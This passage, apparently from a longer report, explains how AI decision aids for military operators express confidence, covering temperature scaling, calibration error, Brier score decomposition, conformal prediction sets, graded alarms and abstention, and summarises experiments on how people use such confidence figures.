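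Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5, and the percentages become 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still answers "armoured vehicle" and its accuracy does not change. But the operator may react differently, because if the display labels everything above 80% as "high confidence", this image no longer gets the label.

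### Fitting the temperature

Engineers choose the temperature using held-out data, labelled images that the network was not trained on. For each image, they take the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class and calculate a penalty, the negative of its natural logarithm. The penalty for the image above is 0.17 if it shows an armoured vehicle and 3.17 if it shows a car, to which the classifier assigned 4%. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty.

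Suppose that 100 held-out images all produced outputs of 4, 2 and 1, and that 63 of them showed armoured vehicles, 23 trucks and 14 cars. The average penalty is 1.05 at a temperature of 1, 0.90 at 2 and 0.93 at 3. The best temperature is 2, because the percentages then match how often each vehicle appeared. Real images produce many different outputs, and one temperature is used for all of them, so the match is approximate.

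The held-out set must also include some images the classifier gets wrong. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the classifier gets every held-out image right, the penalty keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The correction would then push every displayed figure towards 100%. A small set can easily contain no mistakes, since a classifier that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all of 20 images right. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the classifier more confident.

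### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how well stated confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error. Engineers group the test cases by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average stated confidence|

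Suppose the vehicle classifier is tested on 1,000 cases. In 600 of them its confidence is 90% and it is right 70% of the time, and in the other 400 its confidence is 60% and it is right 55% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so its confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. The largest gap in any group, here 0.20, is the maximum calibration error, which is more relevant to a crew that acts only on high-confidence recommendations.

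Most of the uncorrected networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error between 0.04 and 0.10. One network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an error of 0.165, which temperature scaling cut to 0.013. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers fitted to only 5,000 held-out images, increased the error to 0.255.

A classifier can have a low calibration error overall because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose the classifier assigns 75% confidence to each of a large group of images, half of them taken in clear air and half in dust. If it is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in dust, it is right 75% of the time overall, and the calibration error is zero. An operator working in a dust storm would see a figure 15 points too high. So a supplier's calibration figure is informative only if the supplier also reports it separately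 for the conditions in which the crew will work.

### Calibration and resolution

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding which recommendations to check. The classifier in the example is right in 640 of its 1,000 cases (420 of the 600 and 220 of the 400). If it showed 64% beside every recommendation, its calibration error would be zero, but the operator would have no reason to check one recommendation rather than another. To guide checking, the score also needs resolution, which means that it differs between the cases the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

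The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. In a group where the system states p and is right in a share q of cases, the average squared difference is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² disappears if the system is calibrated. If m is the overall share of right answers, the group average of q(1 − q) equals m(1 − m) minus the group average of (q − m)². The whole score is therefore:

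Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The Brier score can be split into calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms. The first two are averages over groups of recommendations with the same confidence score, weighted by group size. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the system is right overall. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this result to Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability", although it does not measure the share of recommendations that are correct.

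The table compares four displays for classifiers that are all right 64% of the time, so the uncertainty is 0.230 in every row.

| What the display shows | Expected calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in 600 cases (70% right), 60% in 400 (55% right) | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.250 |
| 64% in every case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 70% in the same 600 cases, 55% in the same 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.225 |
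| 88% in 500 cases, 40% in 500, both accurate | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.173 |

The uncorrected display scores worse than one that always shows 64%, because its calibration term is larger than its resolution. Correcting the figures to 70% and 55% removes the calibration term, but the display still scores barely better than the constant 64%. The last display is no better calibrated than the corrected one but has about ten times the resolution. An operator using it would know to check the 500 doubtful cases, which contain 300 of the 360 errors.

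By comparison, the students' drone labels had a resolution of about 0.02, and the icing aid's two confidence levels would have had a resolution of about 0.10 if they had been used equally often.

Temperature scaling mainly improves calibration. It cannot change how a two-class classifier ranks cases by confidence, and with more classes it can change the ranking only to a limited extent. A designer who wants better resolution usually needs better sensors, more varied training data or a second source of evidence.

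### New terrain, a new mix of vehicles and decoys

Temperature scaling relies on the cases in the field resembling the held-out data, an assumption that Guo and colleagues state. Conformal prediction, which shows a set of possible answers, relies on a similar assumption. In war, the cases in the field often differ from the held-out data.

A model's calibration can get worse when images look different from those it was trained on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises the results as a decline in both accuracy and calibration. Maven's accuracy on tanks dropped sharply in snow, and a calibration temperature fitted to images without snow would not ensure that its stated confidence fell by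 the same amount.

The mix of vehicles can also change while the images look the same. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test data were armoured, and images that scored 84% showed armoured vehicles 84% of the time. That score is equivalent to odds of 5.25 to 1. In a district where only one vehicle in ten is armoured, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 0.58 to 1, so the correct figure for the same image is 37%. The operator would still see a clear, ordinary picture and a score of 84%, more than twice the correct figure.

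Decoys cause a further problem, because softmax divides 100% among the classes the network knows and leaves nothing for "none of these". It uses only the differences between the raw outputs, so an image with outputs of −4, −6 and −7, which fits all three classes poorly, still gets 84%, 11% and 4%. A good decoy may produce the same raw outputs as a real armoured vehicle. If 63 of every 100 images marked 63% are armoured vehicles, and the enemy adds 50 decoys that get the same score, only 63 of the 150 (42%) will be armoured vehicles. The enemy can add decoys after the engineers have fitted the temperature, so no fixed correction can allow for them.

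Engineers can make confidence scores more robust by using an ensemble, a method that *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) applied to neural networks. They train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. For a familiar image, three networks might give probabilities of 86%, 84% and 82% that it shows an armoured vehicle, which average to 84%. For an unfamiliar image, they might give 84%, 45% and 30%, and this disagreement lowers the displayed confidence to 53%.

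*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) measured calibration on small photographs with five levels of added noise. From the lowest level to the highest, the expected calibration error rose from 0.102 to 0.293 for a single network and from 0.051 to 0.184 for an ensemble. The ensemble was better calibrated at every level, but its error more than tripled. Networks trained on the same images can also share weaknesses, so a convincing decoy may fool all of them.

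Another approach, shift detection, uses software to compare incoming images, or the classifier's outputs, with the test data and give a warning when they differ. The software might detect that the largest raw output is −4 when armoured vehicles normally produce about 4, a difference that the softmax percentages hide. It could detect a changed mix of vehicles only by counting classes over many images. After a warning, the operator would know that the percentages may no longer apply, but engineers would need newly labelled cases to work out the correct ones. A decoy that closely resembles a real vehicle might not trigger a warning.

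### Confidence from language models

A language model that summarises reports or recommends a course of action writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a short list of classes. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods of estimating the model's confidence by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or confidence that the model states in words or numbers.

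Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. If a model gives 45% to "hostile" and 35% to "enemy", neither figure reflects the 80% it gives to their shared meaning. Calibration also depends on how the confidence score is calculated. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error was 0.576 when confidence came from the total log-probability of the answer's tokens and 0.383 when it came from the average per token. A third method, which asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the reply "True", had an error of 0.320 or 0.339, depending on the wording of the prompt. Even the lowest of these errors is more than twice that of the uncorrected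 vehicle classifier in the example.

Asking a model to state its confidence is easier than using its token probabilities, and it works with commercial systems that do not reveal them. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Recalibration could replace "99%" with the model's true accuracy, but most answers would still have the same figure, so it would not help an operator tell which of them were wrong. The spread of the models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence did.

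To measure agreement, the software asks the same question several times and counts the answers. If seven of ten replies are "hostile", the confidence is 70%. Repeating the question multiplies the computing needed, and a model that misreads a report once may misread it the same way every time. Some researchers therefore compare answers from different models, which often make different mistakes.

How developers train language models affects all these measures. Mattei and Loureiro cite research finding that models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration. *Position* (2026) also describes modern models as often overconfident and notes that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration.

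Further training can partly correct poor calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method called CalibSFT. In one test, the software sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one and averaged the confidence the model had stated each time it gave that answer. CalibSFT reduced the expected calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions similar to those used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on others. After the extra training, the model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before.

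None of the three approaches is clearly the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes one study that found stated confidence better than token-based probabilities, another that found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third that found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the ranking can change with how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. The military would therefore need to test a model's confidence on the reports and questions its own staff will give it.

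### Miscalibration that users do not notice

People seldom realise when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

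Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI and then did 30 more tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, they got no feedback on the practice tasks either. In the second, the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback after each practice task.

| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
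|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the miscalibration, not told | 29% | – | 26% |
| Recognised the miscalibration, told | 76% | – | 74% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right, not told | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right, told | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, not told | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, told | 32% | 29% | 32% |
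| Gain in accuracy over first answers, not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers, told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

The table shows switches instead of the published disuse rate because that rate appears to include tasks on which the participant already agreed with the AI, as the West Point figures did.

Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of its advice. People accepted more wrong answers when the confidence was overstated and passed up correct ones when it was understated. Most participants in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

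Operators would struggle to tell from experience that a confidence score is too high. If a system reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, even an operator who learned the outcome of every case would need about 140 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Operators who seldom get feedback may never learn that many outcomes.

People who were told that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its correct ones. This suggests that they became less willing to accept its answers in general, but little or no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their trust in the AI's predictions averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the group that had not been told, although the predictions were equally accurate. Li and colleagues combined the warning with feedback, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.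 The two experiments also ran one after the other, with different people. Still, the results suggest that a warning in the manual is less effective than correcting the confidence score itself.

Li and colleagues called the AI well calibrated if its average confidence matched its overall accuracy. An AI that was right 70% of the time would meet this definition even if it showed 70% confidence every time. Their results therefore concern the general level of confidence, and a display with better resolution might have helped people more.

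### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a perfectly calibrated confidence score can prevent a rational user from making the best decisions. They assume that a rational user who would act at a given level of confidence would also act if the machine's confidence, or their own, were higher. The problem arises because calibration holds on average over all users and cases, but not necessarily for the cases in which the operator has a particular opinion.

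The invented figures below show how many vehicles are hostile in 200 cases. The machine's confidence scores are calibrated, because 40 of the 100 vehicles marked 40% are hostile, and so are 60 of the 100 marked 60%. Vehicles that the operator thinks are probably hostile are hostile slightly more often than the others.

| Operator's own view | Machine states 40% | Machine states 60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
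| Probably not hostile | 12 of 20 hostile | 16 of 40 hostile | 28 of 60 |
| Probably hostile | 28 of 80 hostile | 44 of 60 hostile | 72 of 140 |
| All | 40 of 100 hostile | 60 of 100 hostile | 100 of 200 |

When the operator's confidence and the machine's are both low, the vehicle is more likely than not to be hostile. This could happen if camouflage nets hid the features of those 20 vehicles from both. The best policy is to call a vehicle hostile when both confidences are high or both are low, which gives 132 right decisions. But hardly anyone would adopt a rule under which higher confidence from the machine makes a doubtful operator *less* willing to call a vehicle hostile. Without such a rule, the best policy is to call a vehicle hostile only when both confidences are high, which gives 128.

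Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the machine separately for each level of the operator's confidence, a form of what computer scientists call multicalibration. In the example, a doubtful operator would see 60% for the 20 vehicles and 40% for the 40 vehicles. The other operator would see 35% and 73%. A simple rule of calling a vehicle hostile when the score is above 50% then gives all 132 right decisions. The drawback is that operators have to record their own view before they see the machine's.

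Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in real decisions by reanalysing 15,063 judgements by 471 people in the United States, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, identified cities or guessed incomes with AI advice. The city task was the only one in which people's final confidence separated the two possible outcomes better than the AI's did. It was also the task in which the chance of the predicted outcome rose most consistently with both the AI's confidence and the person's own. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

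### An experiment with cards

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people online to guess whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 would be red or black. Participants saw 21 of the cards, stated their confidence, saw the AI's figure for the chance of red and could then revise their guess. The AI's figure was calibrated across all the piles, but the true share of red cards in any one pile was somewhat higher or lower than that figure.

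One group saw a fair sample of the cards. For a second group, the researchers biased the sample in the same direction as the AI's error, so if the AI's figure for red was too high, the participant also saw too many red cards. For a third group, they biased the sample in the opposite direction.

The group that shared the AI's errors had the best-calibrated confidence scores, with an expected calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.055 for the group with the fair sample and 0.090 for the group with opposite errors. But it did worst of the three. When participants had started with the less likely colour, those in the other two groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

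The display does not fully explain that difference, because the groups also saw different evidence. A person whose sample errs in the same direction as the AI is less likely to spot the AI's mistakes, whatever figure it shows. The highest accuracy participants could have reached with a sensible rule was also almost the same in all three groups, so the limit in the 2023 theory explains little of the gap, and people mostly fell short of that accuracy for other reasons.

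A fourth group tested the proposed solution more cleanly. Its cards had the same bias towards the AI's errors, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures for each level of participants' confidence, using data from 302 of the people they recruited. Participants in this group ended on the better guess about 2 percentage points more often than those who saw the original figures. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. This is a modest result, because operators most need help when they start out wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that more calibration data would increase the gain.

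Fitting the machine's confidence to the user's may also make the system easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compared how much a learner would lose before finding the best policy with and without this alignment. Without it, the learner has to work out what to do for every combination of personal confidence and AI confidence. In the card game, which has four levels of personal confidence and 12 possible AI figures, that means 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of personal confidence, or four in all.

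Let H be the number of levels of personal confidence, B the number of AI confidence figures and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, the expected loss in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a suitable learning method keeps it to at most the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B. The theory assumes an ideal learner who finds out the right answer after every decision, but operators often do not find out.

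Fatigue could undermine this kind of fitting, which assumes that a given level of confidence from the operator always corresponds to the same chance of being right. If sleep loss caused the Navy sonar operators' greater confidence in their false alarms, a display fitted to their confidence when rested would be wrong for them at 4 a.m. Engineers would also need calibration data from night watches, with the true identity of each contact established afterwards.

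## Graded alarms, sets of possible answers and withheld advice

A system can convey its uncertainty without showing a percentage. It can use colours to separate likely threats from doubtful ones, list several possible answers, or give no recommendation when its confidence is low. The operator does not have to interpret a confidence score, but the software still calculates one for every case, so poor calibration can make these designs unreliable too.

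### Alarms for rare threats

An aid can classify nearly every object correctly even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose that 2% of objects are threats, and that the aid raises an alarm for 95% of the threats and for 5% of the harmless objects. Among 10,000 objects, it raises 190 correct alarms and 490 false ones. Only 28% of its alarms are correct, although it classifies 95% of all objects correctly.

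People who work with systems that give many false alarms often respond late to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled experiments on how people respond to alarms. When the share of correct alarms was 10 percentage points lower, the share that people accepted without checking was about 7 points lower, and the share they checked was about 5 points higher.

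A graded alarm divides the same alarms into those more likely and those less likely to be real threats. In the table, the red level starts at a score that only 0.5% of harmless objects reach. If the scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, about 76% of threats reach that score.

| 10,000 objects | Threats | Harmless objects | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 152 | 49 | 76% |
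| Yellow alarm | 38 | 441 | 8% |
| All alarms | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,310 | 0.1% |

The colours give the operator evidence about the individual case, so they can improve discrimination. They don't help the operator find the 10 threats that the aid missed, and an operator who learns to ignore yellow alarms will overlook another 38, nearly a fifth of the total. Ignoring yellow alarms makes sense only if missing a threat is less than about 12 times as harmful as responding to a harmless object.

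### Experiments with graded alarms

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988 and tested them on people who also had to keep a cursor on a target. Grading helped people deal with the alarms when the cursor task was difficult and did not affect the cursor task, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007).

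*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a plain alarm with a graded one while people also did a second task. The plain alarm was right 43% of the time, and people responded to about 70% of its alarms. The graded version split the same alarms into red ones, which were right 88% of the time, and yellow ones, which were right 29% of the time. People responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow ones. They trusted the graded alarm more and did better at both tasks with it.

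Grading therefore made people ignore more alarms, but mostly the ones that were likely to be false. At these rates, if they had nothing to check the alarms against, they would have made about 20 unnecessary responses in every 100 alarms, compared with 40 for the plain alarm. They would also have caught about 27 of the 43 real problems, compared with 30 for the plain alarm.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then tested whether a further level would help. Their 44 students did subtraction problems while an automatic system inspected containers of chemicals. After each alarm, a student had five seconds to decide whether to order a repair, with no other information about the container. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each version of the alarm flagged 68. Students lost the same number of points for either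 kind of mistake. Before the test, the researchers told these students how often each colour was right.

| | Plain alarm | Three-level system | Four-level system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarms answered | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber alarms answered | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow alarms answered | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Unnecessary repairs, estimated | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty containers ignored despite an alarm, estimated | 13 | 12 | 9 |

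The estimates combine the average responses with the share of correct alarms at each level. They agree with the published tests, in which mistakes fell significantly with each added level. The drop came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

The students with the plain alarm made about 35 mistakes, more than the 29 they would have made by ignoring every alarm. With either graded system, the best policy would have led to about 17 mistakes. Under these scoring rules, the fourth level therefore gave a perfect user no further benefit. It helped the students because they dismissed nearly all of the least reliable alarms.

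Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced the four levels to two by treating yellow like green. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter cut-off might work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?*. The strict plain alarm and the four-level system both improved discrimination compared with an oversensitive plain alarm. People missed the fewest real problems with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did.

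In the example with rare threats, the strict alarm, a plain alarm that sounds only at the red level, flags 152 of the 200 threats, while the oversensitive one flags 190. But if operators respond to every strict alarm and to fewer than 80% of the oversensitive ones, they will catch more threats with the strict alarm. Lowering the cut-off to avoid missing threats can therefore cause a crew to miss more of them.

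### When grading does not help

Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert on student pilots, 12 in each of two experiments. The pilots kept a cursor inside a box, as a substitute for flying, while watching a small traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles. The graded alerts did not improve their detection of conflicts overall. In the first experiment, grading increased their error on the cursor task by about 7%. In the second, when the cursor was hard to control, they detected conflicts less accurately with graded alerts than with plain ones.

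The grading in these experiments added little information. The plain alert was right 78% of the time in the first experiment and 72% in the second, while the top level of the graded alert was right 81% and 71% of the time. The pilots had no reason to ignore the plain alert. Amber alerts marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, which were also the hardest for the pilots to judge.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found a larger disadvantage for graded alarms. Eighteen students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The graded alarm had four messages, from "danger" to "safe". With the 90% aid, the students' sensitivity (d′) was 1.87 when the alarm was graded and about 2.8 when it was plain. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56, so the graded group would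 have done better by always following it. The format made no significant difference with the 70% and 80% aids.

This evidence is thin, with six students at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which can bias a comparison between people and the aid. The milder messages may have prompted students to overrule an aid that was usually right, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

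None of these graded-alarm experiments deliberately tired the participants. A tired operator has to remember only what each colour means, and grading can save time by reducing unnecessary responses. But if tired operators distinguish less between red and yellow, as the sleep-deprived students did between good and mediocre advisers, they will lose some of the benefit. Wickens and Colcombe's results with the difficult cursor task are another reason for caution, because a tired operator may also have little attention to spare.

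### When the alarm is better than the operator

In principle, operators who can inspect the evidence themselves should do better with an alarm than either they or the alarm would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who sorted faulty products from sound ones by the lengths of bars on a screen. They aimed for a task that people working alone would get right about 80% of the time. Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time.

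Students relied too little on the better aid. They trusted it about as much as their own work, although it was more accurate. Feedback after each decision increased their reliance and improved their discrimination. Students relied too much on the poorer aid, and feedback did not correct this.

People have little to gain by second-guessing a very good aid. If a person who is right 80% of the time perfectly combines their own evidence with the advice of an aid that is right 90% of the time, the two will be right about 92% of the time, two points better than accepting every recommendation. Imperfect use can easily lose more than that. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, the best possible result is about 83%. If fatigue lowers the operator's sensitivity (d′) from about 1.7 to 1, the best possible result with the 90% aid is barely above 90%, so the operator adds almost nothing.

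Zhou's results with the plain alarm show a similar pattern. The students' d′ exceeded the aid's by about 70% when the aid was 70% reliable, by 41% at 80% reliability and by 11% at 90%. Even a small contribution matters if the operator catches the most harmful errors, but neither experiment distinguished errors by how much harm they would do.

### Sets of possible answers

An aid can list every plausible answer instead of grading its alarm. *Conformal prediction* is a method of building these lists so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer.

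Engineers start with held-out data, say 99 labelled images of vehicles. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. A classifier that gave 80% to the true answer has an error score of 0.20. They then sort the scores and take one of them as the cut-off. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the general rule:

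rank of the cut-off = (number of cases + 1) × (1 − permitted error rate), rounded up

With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.65. For a new image, the display lists every answer with an error score of 0.65 or less, which means a probability of at least 35%. If the classifier gives 50% to armoured vehicle, 38% to truck and 12% to car, the scores are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.88, so the operator sees "armoured vehicle or truck".

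The method works because the score of the new image's true answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the image comes from the same source as the 99 others. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being low enough for the true answer to appear in the list. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, because conformal prediction compensates by moving the cut-off, without correcting the probabilities as temperature scaling does.

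### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cases and all the batches of calibration images engineers might have collected. With a batch of 99 images, the true rate for the resulting cut-off will usually lie between 83% and 95%.

An aid that lists possible answers can include the right one at a high average rate and still miss every rare threat. If 2% of objects are threats, an aid that always lists only "harmless" includes the right answer 98% of the time. Engineers can guarantee a rate for threats by giving them their own cut-off, but they need enough labelled threats to calculate it. They would have to label about 5,000 objects to find 99 threats.

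*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explains what this means for the person using the lists. If the lists for actual threats include "threat" only 60% of the time, an ideal expert, who picks the right answer whenever it is listed, will identify 60% of threats. A person who guesses at random from lists of two will identify 30%.

Lists of possible answers that include the right one 90% of the time overall can be right less often when they contain a single answer. For example, if 60% of the lists contain one answer and those are right 86% of the time, while longer lists include the right answer 96% of the time, the overall rate is 90%. Tired operators would probably be most tempted to accept the single answers without checking.

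The standard version's guarantee also fails if the data shift even slightly over time, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes. Other versions adjust the cut-off as they go and aim for the intended error rate on average over time, but the software then needs the true answers, which may never become known at sea.

The simple rule can also produce an empty list. With a cut-off of 0.65, an image that the classifier scores at 34%, 33% and 33% has no answer above the required 35%. A blank box would appear when the classifier's output is most uncertain, and a tired operator might take it to mean nothing is there.

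### Trials with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with people recruited online. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some worked without help, some always saw the machine's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal list whose length varied. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

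The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 answers for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names. In all three tasks, people who saw them were significantly more accurate than people who always saw three answers. People did not always decide faster with the lists than without help.

The trial shows that a list is more useful when its length reflects the machine's uncertainty. No group saw only the machine's top answer, which was right 91% of the time for names, so the trial does not show whether a list is better than a single recommendation. Participants had no time limit, and Cresswell and colleagues did not deliberately tire them.

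It is also not obvious how a person should best use such a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory does not settle this, whereas a calibrated probability can go directly into a decision rule. An operator who sees "armoured vehicle or truck" cannot tell that the first has a probability of 50% and the second 38%. Cresswell and colleagues withheld both the probabilities and the order of likelihood.

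Showing a tired operator two possible answers prevents them from accepting the machine's output with a single click. They have to look for something that distinguishes the two answers, and the list narrows down what to look for. This takes time, and the operator must still be able to read the image. Someone too tired to do so may choose at random or take the first answer.

### Withholding doubtful advice

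When a decision has only two possible answers, such as hostile or friendly, a list of both amounts to no advice. Designers can get the same result more simply by having the system *abstain*, or give no recommendation, when its confidence is below a threshold.

In the drone experiment with students, showing only the aid's highly confident recommendations would have raised its reliability from 75% to 90% on the missions where it gave advice. Students would have had to decide alone on the other missions. They were about as accurate in practice without the aid (83%) as with its less confident advice (82%), so withholding that advice would probably have made almost no difference to the accuracy of these rested students.

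The loss is also small in theory for a weaker operator. A person with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time alone and could reach 71% at best with advice that is right 60% of the time. But advice that is usually wrong can be more useful than advice that is close to a coin toss. The icing aid was right only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. If there had been only two possible responses, a person with a d′ of 1 could have reached 78% by leaning towards the opposite of what it recommended, which would be impossible if the aid abstained.

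When the machine withholds advice on doubtful cases, the operator must decide them without help, and at night these may be the cases that a tired person handles worst. A poor sonar image is likely to be hard for both the machine and the operator. The advice the machine still gives is more reliable, which may encourage the operator to stop checking it. The screen needs a distinct sign for "no recommendation" so that operators do not take a blank as evidence about the contact, as the crew of the Gettysburg did.

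*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) applies the same idea to lists of possible answers. The software uses records of people's answers to learn when to show a list and when to withhold it. For it to decide well on a night watch, those records would have to include answers from tired people.

Zhou tested the reverse arrangement, in which the aid handled the cases it judged safe and hid them from the student. At the planned error rates, the 90% aid would hide 66 of every 100 images, including 3 of the 30 that contained a forbidden item. The 70% aid would hide 58, including 9 of the 30. Students with the 90% aid gave this arrangement their highest trust ratings, while those with the 70% aid considered it unacceptable.

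Hiding the cases an aid judges safe spares a tired operator most of the searching. In the earlier example of rare threats, the operator would inspect 680 objects instead of 10,000. However, nobody can catch a threat that the aid hides by mistake. The aid would hide 10 of the 200 threats, and many more if it started to fail without the crew noticing.

### Compulsory checks

A system can also block a "yes" until the operator has opened the evidence. Two studies of optional checks give some idea of the benefits. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people dealt with alarms more accurately when they could check them. Checking made them worse at the second task with the plain alarm, but not with the graded one. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking more demanding and found no advantage of graded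 alarms over plain ones. But people who choose to check may pay more attention than people who have to.

When most alarms are false, checking them all wastes a lot of time. A full check took about 20 seconds in the Berlin control room. At that rate, checking all 680 alarms in the example of rare threats would take nearly four hours, while checking only the 201 red ones would take a little over one. In an emergency like the one the Patriot crew faced in Kuwait, even a single check can take too long.

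Compulsory checks can ensure that operators open a reading, but not that they take it in. In the first 2012 experiment, most of the rested Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis had already opened every reading they needed, so a compulsory check could not have helped them. It would also have changed little for the sleep-deprived students in 2011, who checked almost everything by choice.

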